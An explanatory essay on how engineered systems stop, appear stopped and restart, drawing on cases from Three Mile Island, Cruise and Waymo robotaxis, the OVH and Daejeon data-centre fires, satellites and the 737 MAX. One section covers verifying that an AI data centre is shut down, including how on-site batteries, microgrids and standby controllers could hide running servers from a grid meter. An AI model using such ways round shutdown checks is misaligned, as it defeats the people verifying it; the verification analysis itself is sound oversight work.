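Designers of driverless cars usually treat a standstill as the safe state, preferably at the side of the road. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her severely. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact, but with a person under the car it was safest to stay put. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023.

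During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stopped robotaxis obstructed traffic. The cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

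Waymo says that waiting for confirmation had worked during smaller outages. One car hesitating at a junction is a nuisance, but many doing so across a city can hold up emergency vehicles. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes in a commentary on the outage that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the streets might require moving them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's systems treat each car separately. The harm from a stop can therefore depend on how many systems stop at once, as it would with an AI service that many businesses rely on.

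A humanoid robot keeps its balance by continually adjusting its joints, so it is likely to fall if someone cuts the power. The fall may damage only the robot if the floor is empty, but a robot that falls on a staircase could crush a person below. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, is therefore a poor choice for a humanoid when people are nearby.

### Weighing the harm of stopping

The cases suggest that a system should stop when continuing has a higher expected harm than stopping. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over the possible outcomes.

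Suppose a driverless car receives a warning that its brakes may be failing. From past experience, five percent of such warnings are real. If the fault is real and the car drives on, the expected harm is 100 units, so the expected harm of driving on after a warning is 5 units (0.05 × 100). Stopping immediately prevents that harm, but another car may run into the stopped one. The expected harm from that risk is 1 unit on a quiet street, where a collision is unlikely, and 20 units in the fast lane of a motorway. The car should therefore stop on the quiet street and keep moving on the motorway, at least until it reaches somewhere safer.

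The car might also query a remote operator, who takes ten seconds to reply and is always right. If the fault is real, driving for those ten seconds causes 60 units of harm on average, and the car then still has to stop. The expected harm from querying the operator is therefore 3.05 units on the quiet street (0.05 × 61) and 4 units on the motorway (0.05 × 80).

| Place | Stop at once | Drive on | Ask first |
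|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 1 | 5 | 3.05 |
| Fast lane | 20 | 5 | 4 |

On the quiet street, asking the operator is worse than stopping at once because the answer, though always right, comes too late. On the motorway, asking is the best of the three options, but only by a small margin. If a slower answer raised the harm during the wait from 60 units to 85, driving on without asking would be better.

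The main argument for simple stops is that working out which action does least harm takes time, and the danger may grow in the meantime. The IAEA advisers' report says that automatic safety systems must act as soon as something seriously threatens the plant. It criticises the RBMK because preventing an accident depended on quick action by its operators. The backlog at Waymo shows that consultation can take longest when many machines need it at once. To avoid delay, the international standard for emergency stops says that people should not have to consider the effects before pressing the button.

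Designers can do most of the work of comparing harms in advance, when they have time for calculations and tests, and build the result into the machine. But they need to know the relevant harms and estimate realistically how likely each one is. At Chernobyl, engineers had measured the dangerous effect and then apparently assumed that the conditions for it would never occur. A rule for comparing harms would not have corrected that assumption.

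### Stopping in stages

Staged shutdown is a compromise between stopping immediately and taking time to decide. The system first takes a mild step that is unlikely to do harm, such as slowing down or reducing heat. If the danger continues or gets worse, it takes stronger steps, ending with a full emergency stop. The early steps give people time to find out what is wrong, and the final stop still works if they do not respond. A category 1 stop, in which a machine brakes under power before the power goes off, is a short version of this.

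Contractors writing in NPT Procestechnologie describe a plant that turns heavy oil residue into lighter products. Its reactor runs at more than 400 °C and 120 times atmospheric pressure, and the reactions that give off heat have to stay in balance with those that absorb it. An emergency shutdown can leave solid carbon, known as coke, in the equipment, which prolongs the shutdown. The contractors therefore designed a staged "cutback system" that responds to eight conditions, from a loss of fresh gas to a very high reactor temperature. Depending on the condition, it can cool the incoming oil or gas, bring in a substitute supply, or gradually lower the pressure. More serious conditions take priority over milder ones. If the temperature becomes extreme, the ordinary emergency shutdown overrides the cutback system.

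The contractors expect this arrangement to cause fewer emergency shutdowns, and so fewer restarts, which are also risky. Their argument is plausible, but they built the system and give no figures for how often it has worked. Staging also adds sensors, settings and control actions, any of which can fail, and each mild step takes time that a real emergency may not allow. The cutback system has its own instruments, most of them duplicated, partly to reduce false alarms. It also waits briefly before acting, in case an operator is already dealing with the problem.

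A legged robot can begin a stop by lowering its body to the ground. The software for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, offers one stop that cuts motor power immediately and another that lets the robot settle first. Settling is better on a staircase if the robot's controls still work. If the controls have failed, the immediate cut may be the only reliable stop, even though the robot will fall.

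Fleets can also stop in stages. As the San Francisco power cut continued, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and then returned them to their depots in waves. Since the outage, it has been giving cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should leave fewer cars stranded, but it also means relying more on the car's software at junctions where it would previously have requested help.

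Designers may also choose gradual stops for reasons largely unrelated to safety. The RBMK's designers wanted to avoid sudden losses of power in regions where one plant supplied much of the electricity. They therefore planned to reduce power in a controlled way in most emergencies and to drop all the rods only if the plant lost its electricity supply completely. The Soviet commission objected that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it served the power grid. After the accident, engineers developed a separate fast shutdown system for these reactors that could fully insert its rods in 2.5 seconds.

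## When a system reads as off but is not

A mechanic who opens a machine and a firefighter who sprays water into a burning server room both depend on the equipment being off. Two independent faults can mislead them. The equipment may still hold energy after someone switches it off, or an indicator may show that a stop command was sent when the equipment has not stopped. For example, a lamp may correctly show that a machine's main switch is open while parts inside still hold a dangerous charge.

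### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators and shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system had risen, so a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant escaped.

A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the accident, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but because the light was wired to the signal, it could not show that the valve had stuck open again.

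The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until operators closed a backup valve in the same line. The core partly melted in the accident. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by a local campaign group, says the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of water in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of its capacity. Part of that water left through another outlet.

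The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. BTW Media, an online outlet, mentions unusually hot drain piping, a sump filling with water and falling coolant pressure. But no instrument combined these signs to show that the valve was open, and the hot pipe was weak evidence because the valve had been leaking before the accident. The commission also found that the operators' training was deficient and that they made some wrong decisions, including turning down the pumps that were replacing the lost water. A better light would have removed one reason for the operators to believe the valve was shut, but it might not have prevented the accident.

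### Measuring the condition instead of the command

One remedy is direct position sensing, in which a switch or other sensor on the valve detects where the moving part is. At Three Mile Island, such a sensor would probably have exposed the fault within seconds. A position sensor can still mislead if it sits on the stem and the stem has broken away from the disc that seals the pipe.

Independent measurement avoids this problem by detecting an effect of the open valve, such as flow in the pipe beyond it. After the accident, the NRC required a reliable position sensor on such valves or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. The measurement also has to be taken in the right place. The float switches at Browns Ferry accurately measured the water level in their own tank while the pipes that needed to be empty were full.

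An indicator can also become wrong without any part breaking. The Joint Research Centre's *Learning from incidents involving power supply failures*, a study of 90 chemical incidents for the European Commission, reports that a dip in supply voltage can make the signals from valves and pumps too weak for the controller to read reliably. After the voltage recovers, a signal may differ from the equipment's real position. In 13 of the incidents, switches, breakers or similar devices failed to open or close when they should have, so the position of a switch handle is only indirect evidence that the circuit is dead.

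### What the switch leaves behind

Motor drives and power supplies commonly contain capacitors, which store electric charge. Opening the main switch does not remove the energy in a capacitor, which is half its capacitance multiplied by the square of the voltage. A drive with a capacitance of 5 millifarads, charged to 600 volts, holds 900 joules (½ × 0.005 × 600²), about two and a half times the strongest shock from a typical hospital defibrillator.

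Designers usually add a resistor that drains the charge. With a 10,000-ohm resistor, the voltage in this example after *t* seconds is 600 × e^(−*t*/50), so it takes about two minutes to fall to 50 volts. A label on the drive might specify a five-minute wait, which leaves a comfortable margin. But if the resistor has burned out, the capacitor may stay charged for much longer, and the drive will look the same from the outside.

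Pressure can also remain, or even rise, after the power fails. At an aluminium plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, a power failure in July 1999 led to an explosion that injured 29 employees. The plant's relief valves should have limited the pressure, but according to the Joint Research Centre, staff routinely disabled leaking valves by closing them off. The centre advises designers to make sure that equipment feeding a blacked-out area, such as a gas-fired boiler, also switches off. Otherwise the boiler keeps supplying steam to vessels whose pumps have stopped.

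A reactor's fuel keeps giving off decay heat after shutdown, as it did at Fukushima, and no switch can stop it. This heat is roughly 6 percent of full power just after the chain reaction stops and still more than 1 percent an hour later. In a reactor that produces 2,700 megawatts of heat, 1 percent is 27 megawatts. Decay heat is why the open valve at Three Mile Island was so dangerous even though the control rods had gone in. Staff have to keep cooling the fuel, so they can't switch everything off when the status board reads "shut down".

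Batteries are harder to make safe than capacitors because a mechanic can't simply short them out and wait. A switch can disconnect a battery from the equipment it feeds, but the battery's own terminals remain live. Data centres contain large numbers of batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies. If the grid fails, these supplies convert the stored energy into alternating current to keep the servers running, usually until diesel generators take over. They do this even when firefighters have requested the power cut, because they can't distinguish it from an accidental one.

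### Strasbourg: a site built to stay on

Shortly after midnight on 10 March 2021, a fire broke out in rooms containing batteries and power supplies at a Strasbourg data centre owned by OVH, a French cloud company. The site had no single cut-off that people could easily reach during a fire. According to the official French investigation, BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), making the site electrically safe required cutting the grid supply, disabling the generators and letting the batteries run down.

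| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm in the building known as SBG2 |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts the backup supplies in SBG2 |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts the backup supplies in three other buildings |
| 01:50 | The grid company cuts the supply from a substation upstream |
| 02:14 | Current is still present in SBG2 |
| 03:28 | No current remains on the site |

The firefighters saw electric arcs when they arrived and held a hose ready while they waited for the power to go off. The local switchgear was too close to the fire, so the grid company cut the supply from the upstream substation. OVH's staff had to disable the generators, which would have started automatically when the grid supply stopped.

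Nobody knew exactly how long the batteries would last. The investigators estimate that the batteries kept supplying current for about 20 minutes after the other sources had stopped. They put the time the site became electrically safe at 02:30, when large-scale use of water began, but their own chronology first reports the absence of current at 03:28. By 02:30 all of SBG2 was burning and the fire was spreading to neighbouring buildings.

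The investigators blame the damage on the building's design, the lack of automatic extinguishers and a shortage of water, as well as the slow disconnection. But they note that OVH had no emergency procedure for cutting the power, and that the backup systems needed for continuous service can hinder rescuers.

In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) reported that it had revised its documents on electrical installations and power cuts at its sites. It was also preparing remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that a fire in one zone would not require cutting off customers elsewhere. This should make the decision to cut the power easier, but firefighters will need to know exactly which zone has no power.

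### Daejeon: the main supply was off

On 26 September 2025, workers at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon were disconnecting lithium-ion batteries on the fifth floor to move them to the basement because of the risk of fire. A fire began at 8:16 p.m. and brought down 709 government systems. Full recovery took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

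In early accounts of the NIRS data center fire, workers and officials said sparks appeared about 40 minutes after the power was cut, Batteries News reported. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police investigation reveals auxiliary power remained on during NIRS data center fire* (2025) later described what the police had found. Workers had reportedly shut off the main power at 7:09 p.m., just over an hour before the fire. But witnesses told the police that nobody had shut off the auxiliary supply, and the switch between the batteries and the uninterruptible power supply appeared to have been left on. The battery that first caught fire was about 80 percent charged, although manufacturers' manuals call for less than 30 percent before transport.

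The police had not yet confirmed this testimony by forensic analysis, but in September 2026 the state auditors published findings that largely agree with it. According to the summary in Financial News' *BAI* (2026), workers dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting their power and did not properly insulate the cable ends. They had switched off only one of the eight battery-rack breakers, as 김 (2026) reports in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, a Korean news report on the audit. The auditors presume, but have not proven, that sparks between racks 4 and 5 started the fire.

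The workers could truthfully have reported that the main power was off. That switch cut off the grid, but the batteries they were about to take apart were still a source of energy. Two of the firms doing the work were not registered for electrical construction, and the data centre had not required the contractors to prepare work plans. A plan listing every energy source would have given a supervisor something to check against the breakers.

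The data centre also had a fire manual, which called for cutting power to the computer room. According to Financial News, staff did not cut the power before the firefighters arrived, and then asked them not to use water.

### Locks, meters and the question OSHA asked

The American lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, is designed to prevent accidents like this during maintenance. After attaching their locks, workers must deal with any energy still inside the machine, for example by draining a capacitor, releasing pressure or blocking a raised part so that it can't fall. They must verify that the machine is isolated before starting work. If energy could build up again to a dangerous level, they must keep checking until the work is finished or the danger has gone.

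Under the rule, a push button does not count as isolation because it acts only through the control circuit. Even with a padlock on the button, the contacts of the relay it is meant to open can weld together, a damaged wire can bypass the button, or a program or second control panel can send a new start signal.

Trying to start the machine can reveal that the lock is on the wrong breaker, but a machine that doesn't start may still have power if a guard is open or the start button is faulty. For electrical work, a separate OSHA rule therefore requires a qualified person to test the circuit with a meter and check for voltage from other sources, such as a generator or battery. A broken meter can show no voltage on a live cable, so for circuits above 600 volts the rule requires checking that the meter works before and after the test. Electricians usually do this by measuring a source they know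 is live.

At Daejeon, a meter on the incoming grid cable would have confirmed that the main power was off, but a meter on the cables between the racks would probably have shown that they were still live. Even disconnected batteries need extra care, because each one keeps a voltage between its terminals. Workers have to separate them into smaller groups and cover the exposed ends.

In 2019 OSHA reopened the question of control circuits with a request for information. It asked whether newer devices were reliable enough to replace isolation for some tasks, and how the rule should treat robots. The case for relaxing the rule is that modern safety circuits, unlike a simple push button, can have two channels that monitor each other and stop the machine if they disagree. Full isolation also takes time, so workers who have to clear a small jam many times a day are tempted to skip it. And some work,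 such as teaching a robot its movements, is impossible without power.

The request did not change the rule, which already exempts minor adjustments during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if the employer provides other effective protection. The argument against going further is that a mechanic can see her own padlock and keep the key in her pocket, but to trust a safety circuit she has to rely on the designer's calculations, the installer's wiring and the current version of the software, none of which she can inspect before reaching into the machine. The circuit may well fail less often than people forget their padlocks, but showing this would require figures for both.

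### Devices that are never fully off

Many computers are designed to stay partly powered when switched off. A server normally contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own processor, memory and network connection. It runs on standby power whenever the server is plugged in, so that an administrator can check the machine's temperature or switch it on from another building. When the administrator's screen lists a server as off, the message usually comes from this controller, still running inside the server. The message is accurate only if "off" means that the main processors have stopped.

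An iPhone can also appear to be off while some of its chips are running. *Evil Never Sleeps* (Classen et al., 2022) found that on recent models, the chips for Bluetooth, ultra-wideband (a short-range radio used to measure distance) and near-field communication (used for contactless payment) could keep running after the main operating system stopped. This let owners locate a lost phone that was switched off. If the phone had shut down because its battery was low, they could still use some cards and passes.

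Apple told owners on the power-off screen that the phone would remain findable after it was switched off, and let them disable this location feature. But the notice did not list the chips that stayed on, so a reader could learn that the phone would still send out a signal without knowing which parts had power.

### Checking a data centre from outside

A data centre's operator could show an inspector a screen that lists every server as off, but the screen would only display what the site's own controllers report. The inspector could get independent evidence by measuring the site's electricity use with her own meter, because servers cannot compute without power.

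It is easier to tell from power readings whether a data centre's AI chips are running than what they are doing, because the first requires only telling a large load from almost none. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments could check each other's compliance. They think it would likely be difficult to classify the chips' activity from measurements such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

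However, a meter on the grid connection would miss power supplied on site. A conference presentation on energy storage (Gerber, 2026) shows batteries outdoors, in indoor rooms and inside the server racks. It also describes a planned data centre with its own microgrid, a local network that would power the site independently. Such a site could run at full load while the grid meter read zero. The inspector would have to find every power source and measure its output, or measure the cables that feed the racks.

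A low power reading does not prove that every server is off. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 servers that each draw 2 kilowatts when busy, for a total of 100 megawatts. With all of them off, their management controllers, at 10 watts each, would still draw half a megawatt. That is as much as 250 busy servers draw, so the reading alone could not rule out that some were running. Opening the breakers that feed the racks would also remove the standby load, so the expected reading would be zero.

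Batteries make it uncertain how long an inspector should wait after cutting a site's other power supplies. If the batteries can carry the full load for 20 minutes, they could run 250 servers, which are one two-hundredth of that load, for almost three days, provided all the stored energy could reach them. Slowing the servers down could extend that time. An inspector who assumes that everything will be off after half an hour could therefore be wrong.

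With access to the building, the inspector could shorten the wait by disconnecting the batteries too, including those in the racks. She can also test the supply to the servers with a voltmeter, as an electrician would before touching a cable. Scher and Thiergart regard physical inspection as a substitute for many remote techniques that are not yet ready.

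## How a stopped system starts again

A power reading of zero shows that a data centre was off when the inspector took it. Whether the data centre stays off depends on its restart paths, the ways a stopped system can start again. Some are useful features, such as a timer that reboots a frozen computer. Others exist only because a part has failed or someone has made a mistake.

ISO 14118, *Safety of machinery* (2017), is the international standard on preventing unexpected start-up, meaning a start that endangers people because nobody expects it. The causes it lists include a fault in the control system, someone touching a start control at the wrong moment, power returning after an interruption, and outside forces such as gravity or wind. Its main remedy is to isolate the machine from its energy sources and release any stored energy. Where the work makes this impractical, designers should prevent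 false start commands from arising, block them before they reach the motor, or have the machine stop again before its movement becomes dangerous.

Someone who misunderstands the system's condition may also start it deliberately, which can be just as harmful. The following table therefore covers a wider range of causes than those above. Its second column is a rough judgement because practice differs between industries.

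| What causes the restart or makes it dangerous | Do shutdown manuals usually cover it? | What closes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Power returns while a start command is still present | Often, as a general warning | No-voltage release |
| A watchdog timer runs out | Rarely | A latch that survives a reboot |
| A remote signal wakes the system | Rarely | Secured isolation, including standby power |
| A second controller takes over | Sometimes, as a reliability feature | One latch that binds both controllers |
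| A part is still in its shutdown position | Only in general terms | A checklist of parts and a start interlock |
| A person misreads the situation | Usually, as a rule for restarting | Separate reset and start, with an independent check between them |

### Power, timers and remote signals

If the power fails while a carpenter is using a table saw with a plain on-off switch, the switch stays on, so the blade will spin again when the power returns, perhaps while she is clearing away the wood. A no-voltage release prevents this. Pressing the start button sends current through a coil, which pulls a set of contacts together, and one of those contacts then keeps the coil supplied. When the power fails, the contacts spring apart, and the saw stays off until someone presses the button again after the power returns.

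This protection is weaker if a computer gives the start command. A program that sends "run" every time it boots has the same effect as a person pressing the button after every power cut. To prevent this, the program has to start with its outputs off and wait for a new command.

Equipment can also malfunction just after it receives power, before its protective logic is working. NASA lost its WIRE infrared telescope in 1999 when the electronics for its explosive bolts fired as they powered up. The designers had included a reset to force the logic into a safe state, but NASA found that the reset was synchronous, so it could not work until the clock had started. Energy Daily's *Wire Failure Untangled* (1999) reports that the resulting surge lasted a fortieth of a second, probably long enough to release the telescope's cover. The frozen hydrogen that cooled the instrument then evaporated. Engineers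 at Utah State University described the behaviour of the chip involved as previously undocumented, so a reviewer who saw the reset in the design could reasonably have concluded that power-up was safe.

A watchdog timer is a counter that restarts a computer when it runs out. Working software keeps resetting the counter, so it normally runs out only if the software has frozen. But it also runs out if somebody stops the program on purpose, and if the computer still has power, it may reboot and start the program again. To prevent this, the stop command has to leave a record that survives the reboot, and the program has to check for that record before it does anything else. Software supervisors create a similar problem because they replace processes that have stopped.

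A standby controller takes over when it no longer receives a regular signal from the main one. Manuals tend to present this as protection against breakdowns, but the signal also stops when an operator switches off the main controller. If each controller keeps its own record of whether the system should be stopped, the standby may then restart the system. A latch in the equipment that both controllers operate is safer, because neither controller can restart the equipment until a person resets the latch.

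Many computers on standby power can also start on a signal from the network. The network card waits for a message containing its address, and the ordinary version of this feature needs no password. An administrator can turn the feature off, but a later update or a replacement part may turn it back on. Unplugging the computer is more reliable, provided it has no battery. Even after engineers have disabled every way they know of to restart a system, proving that no others exist requires analyzing the complete control logic.

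### Two satellites that came back

NASA launched IMAGE in 2000 to study the region of space around the Earth that its magnetic field controls. On 18 December 2005 the satellite stopped transmitting without warning. NASA's *IMAGE Failure Review Board Final Report* (2006) concluded that radiation had probably tripped an electronic switch that supplied power to the radio.

The satellite's power unit could close this switch again, but only if the switch registered as open. After a very brief surge, the switch could open and still register as closed. This behavior was part of the component's design but wasn't in any documentation given to its users. Engineers learned of it in 2001 while investigating a fault on another satellite, when IMAGE was already in orbit.

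With its radio off, IMAGE could not receive a command to turn the radio on. The team waited for a watchdog timer that rebooted the main computer after 72 hours without commands. This did not help, because only the power unit could operate the radio's switch.

The board found one remaining restart path. If the battery voltage fell low enough, the power unit would switch everything off and, once the voltage recovered, repeat its post-launch start-up sequence, which turned on the radio. The voltage might fall far enough during a long passage through the Earth's shadow, and the next one, lasting about 160 minutes, was due in October 2007. A requirements document gave the voltage that would trigger this reset as 21 volts in one place and 24 in another. The board calculated that a reset was likely only if the figure was 24 volts and the battery drained at the fastest estimated rate.

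IMAGE remained silent after the eclipse. "After that, we stopped listening," recalls Patricia Reiff, a member of the science team, in Spaceweather Archive's *Long Dead NASA Spacecraft Wakes Up*.

In January 2018 Scott Tilley, an amateur astronomer in Canada, was searching for a different satellite when he picked up IMAGE's signal. *Latest Updates from NASA on IMAGE Recovery* (Hatfield, 2018) reported that the battery was fully charged and that the power unit was running on a set of electronics the team had believed dead since 2004. NASA could not determine what had caused the reboot. Smithsonian Magazine (2018) reported that Richard Burley, the former mission director, suspected a flaw in the power system. Astronomers who reviewed old data think the reset came during an eclipse between 2014 and 2016, according to American Scientist's *Satellite Lost and Found*. If so, the board had correctly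 identified how IMAGE could restart at least seven years before it did. NASA had only intermittent contact with IMAGE after its return and then lost the signal again.

AMSAT-OSCAR 7, an amateur radio satellite launched in 1974, restarted in a way that nobody had designed. It stopped transmitting in 1981 when its batteries failed, and a radio amateur heard it again in June 2002. The usual explanation is that the batteries had short-circuited and were draining the current from the solar panels. About two decades later, the short circuit probably broke, which let the panels power the radio directly. The satellite has since shut down whenever it enters the Earth's shadow and restarted without a command when it returns to sunlight.

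A fault can keep a system off for years, but further damage may remove the fault and let the system restart. To shut a satellite down permanently, operators have to drain its batteries and disconnect them from the solar panels while they can still send commands. This is equivalent to energy isolation on a machine.

### Eldfisk: a valve left open

The Eldfisk oil platforms, in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, spilled oil in 2014 after a planned restart. On 6 August a faulty circuit card triggered the highest level of emergency shutdown, which cuts all power and opens blowdown valves. These valves release the pressure in the equipment into pipes leading to a flare. According to the *Report of the investigation into an unplanned emergency shutdown* (2015) by Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, the shutdown system worked and kept the platforms in a safe condition.

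Operators resumed production that night with one blowdown valve still open. That was the right position for a shutdown, but during production it let oil run into the flare pipes, then the drains, and then the sea. Between 50 and 70 cubic metres escaped.

The start-up procedure contained the instruction "Reset relevant ESD [emergency shutdown] functions" but did not list the valves to reset or require anyone to check them. It also referred operators to the procedure for the lowest shutdown level, which does not open the blowdown valves automatically. No screen in the control room showed the positions of all these valves together.

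At 02:14 operators in the control room noticed an early sign of the leak, a high liquid level in a vessel on the flare line, but they assumed the liquid was left over from the shutdown. The vessel's outlet valve was also in the wrong position, so an operator opened it, which let the oil flow into the drains. Faulty level switches there gave contradictory readings. Operators did not find and close the blowdown valve until 04:39. Some of them had worked the previous night, dealt with the emergency during the day and begun another shift at 19:00. The shutdown had also switched off the ventilation, and the temperature in the control room had reached 35 °C.

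A valve checklist would have helped, but a tired operator can tick a box without checking the valve. A start interlock could keep the oil outlet shut until sensors detected that every blowdown valve was closed. This would not rely on anyone's memory, but a faulty sensor could delay production or indicate that an open valve was closed.

### Enbridge: pumping oil into a broken pipeline

Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, had a more specific rule than Eldfisk, but its staff did not follow it. On 25 July 2010 controllers in Edmonton were completing a planned shutdown of Line 6B, which carried crude oil through Michigan. At 5:58 p.m. the pipe ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, according to the NTSB accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Controllers received several alarms but did not follow their procedures for a suspected leak, according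 to the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2012). The line stood idle for about ten hours, as planned, while a new shift took over. At about 4 a.m. the controllers started pumping again.

They believed the alarms came from column separation, a gap in the oil inside the pipe. The remedy is to pump in more oil until the gap closes. A leak can look much the same from a control room, with low pressure and more oil entering the pipe than leaving it. The two become easier to distinguish over time, because only a gap eventually fills with oil.

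Enbridge's ten-minute rule limited how long controllers could keep pumping without resolving such a problem. The company adopted it after a rupture in Minnesota in March 1991 spilled 1.7 million gallons, according to The Tyee (2012). At Marshall, controllers pumped for an hour during the first restart and for at least 45 minutes during the second, Michigan Public (2012) reports. A summary by the NTSB (2012) attributes 81 percent of the estimated 843,444 gallons spilled, or about 680,000 gallons, to these two restarts, which took place after the pipe had already broken.

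Residents began reporting a smell to the local emergency number at 9:25 p.m., but nobody called the control room until 11:17 the next morning, according to an NTSB factual report (2012). The Tyee reports that a regional manager who knew why the rule existed had approved a third restart, which did not happen. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, said staff had failed to follow their own shutdown procedures "through three shifts", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*.

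A written time limit offers little protection once the people applying it decide the problem is harmless. The control system could enforce the limit by stopping the pumps after ten minutes. Before another restart, the company could also require evidence from outside the control room, such as a report from someone who has inspected the line. False alarms would then cause longer delays, but a controller could no longer restart the line on a mistaken diagnosis alone.

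### The 737 MAX: a stop that the pilots reversed

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, disabled a dangerous automatic system and restored its power about two and a half minutes later. The stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, tilts to keep the aircraft balanced, an adjustment called trim. An electric motor tilts the stabiliser by turning a long screw. Pilots can operate the motor with thumb switches on their control columns, or turn the screw by hand with wheels beside their seats.

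Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could also operate the motor. It pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. Boeing then told pilots to handle such a fault with the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own, which included turning off two cutout switches between the seats.

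Boeing had changed these switches from the previous model, the 737 NG. Baker and Gates (2019), in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, compared flight manuals and found that the NG's left switch could disable the thumb switches, while its right switch could disable only the automatic commands. On the MAX, either switch disabled both, so pilots could no longer turn off the automation and keep the thumb switches. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed the differences between the models, it mentioned only a change to the switches' labels.

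On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on flight 302 failed shortly after take-off and showed an angle of 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The following times come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020). On the stabiliser's scale, 4 units is neutral and lower settings push the nose down.

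| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, lasting 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Crew trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command, which the crew interrupts and counters | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew turns off the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Crew has restored electric trim and makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
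| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, lasting 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The third MCAS command did not move the stabiliser, so the cutout switches worked as documented. But they also left the stabiliser in a nose-down position and disabled the motor that could have moved it back. To keep the nose up, the pilots had to pull on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working.

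The forces on the tail were probably too great for the hand wheel. Pulling back on the control columns raises the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, which puts more load on the screw. The load also rises roughly with the square of the airspeed. The engines had stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, and the aircraft accelerated from 267 knots just after the first MCAS command to about 367 knots when the crew restored electric trim. That increase is enough to nearly double the load at a given tilt.

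Boeing once published a technique for this problem. Satcom Guru (2019), a blog by the former Boeing engineer Peter Lemme, describes how pilots briefly released the control column, turned the wheel while the load was lower, then pulled again. But releasing the column lets the nose drop, which is dangerous near the ground.

When the crew turned the cutout switches back on, they could use the thumb switches again, but they also reconnected MCAS. They made only two short nose-up inputs with the thumb switches. About five seconds after the second, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed within half a minute, killing all 157 people on board.

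Each time the pilots adjusted the trim with the thumb switches, they reset MCAS, which could then act again if the sensor reading was still too high. Unlike an escalator, MCAS needed no separate start command after a reset, so correcting the trim could lead to another MCAS command. The FAA (2022) lists these repeated commands among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

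Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the accident. The Ethiopian final report identifies the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. According to AINonline (2022), the NTSB argued that the forces would have stayed controllable even with the switches off if the crew had countered those commands with enough nose-up electric trim. France's BEA (2023) agreed about the role of MCAS but criticised the report's analysis of the crew's performance.

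The procedure could work under better conditions. The NTSB describes an earlier Lion Air flight whose pilots used it and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. But it worked best if the pilots first used the motor to bring the stabiliser close to balance. Boeing's checklist mentioned this step only as optional, according to Baker and Gates.

### Keeping what people need

People are more likely to reverse a stop if it takes away something they need. The crew of flight 302 needed to move the stabiliser, and when they could not do it with the hand wheel, the only other way was to use the motor that MCAS also used.

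At Eldfisk, the emergency shutdown cut power to the control room's screens and to the fire and gas detection system. Staff forced the emergency generator to start, mainly to get the screens back, before anyone had confirmed that the platforms were free of gas. Havtil warns that starting the generator could have ignited a leak.

Designers can reduce the temptation to restart a stopped system by keeping the function people need separate from the one they have to stop. Lemme told Baker and Gates that the pilots of flight 302 "would have been fine" if Boeing had kept the older switches and told pilots to turn off only the automatic commands. This is plausible but hard to prove, because two experienced 737 pilots said they knew of no existing procedure that used only one of the switches. Boeing defended the new design by saying that pilots had always learned to turn off both, so it matched their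 training. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant, added that pilots struggling with the controls need a simple action they can perform almost by instinct. If the motor itself is faulty, they also have to cut all its power.

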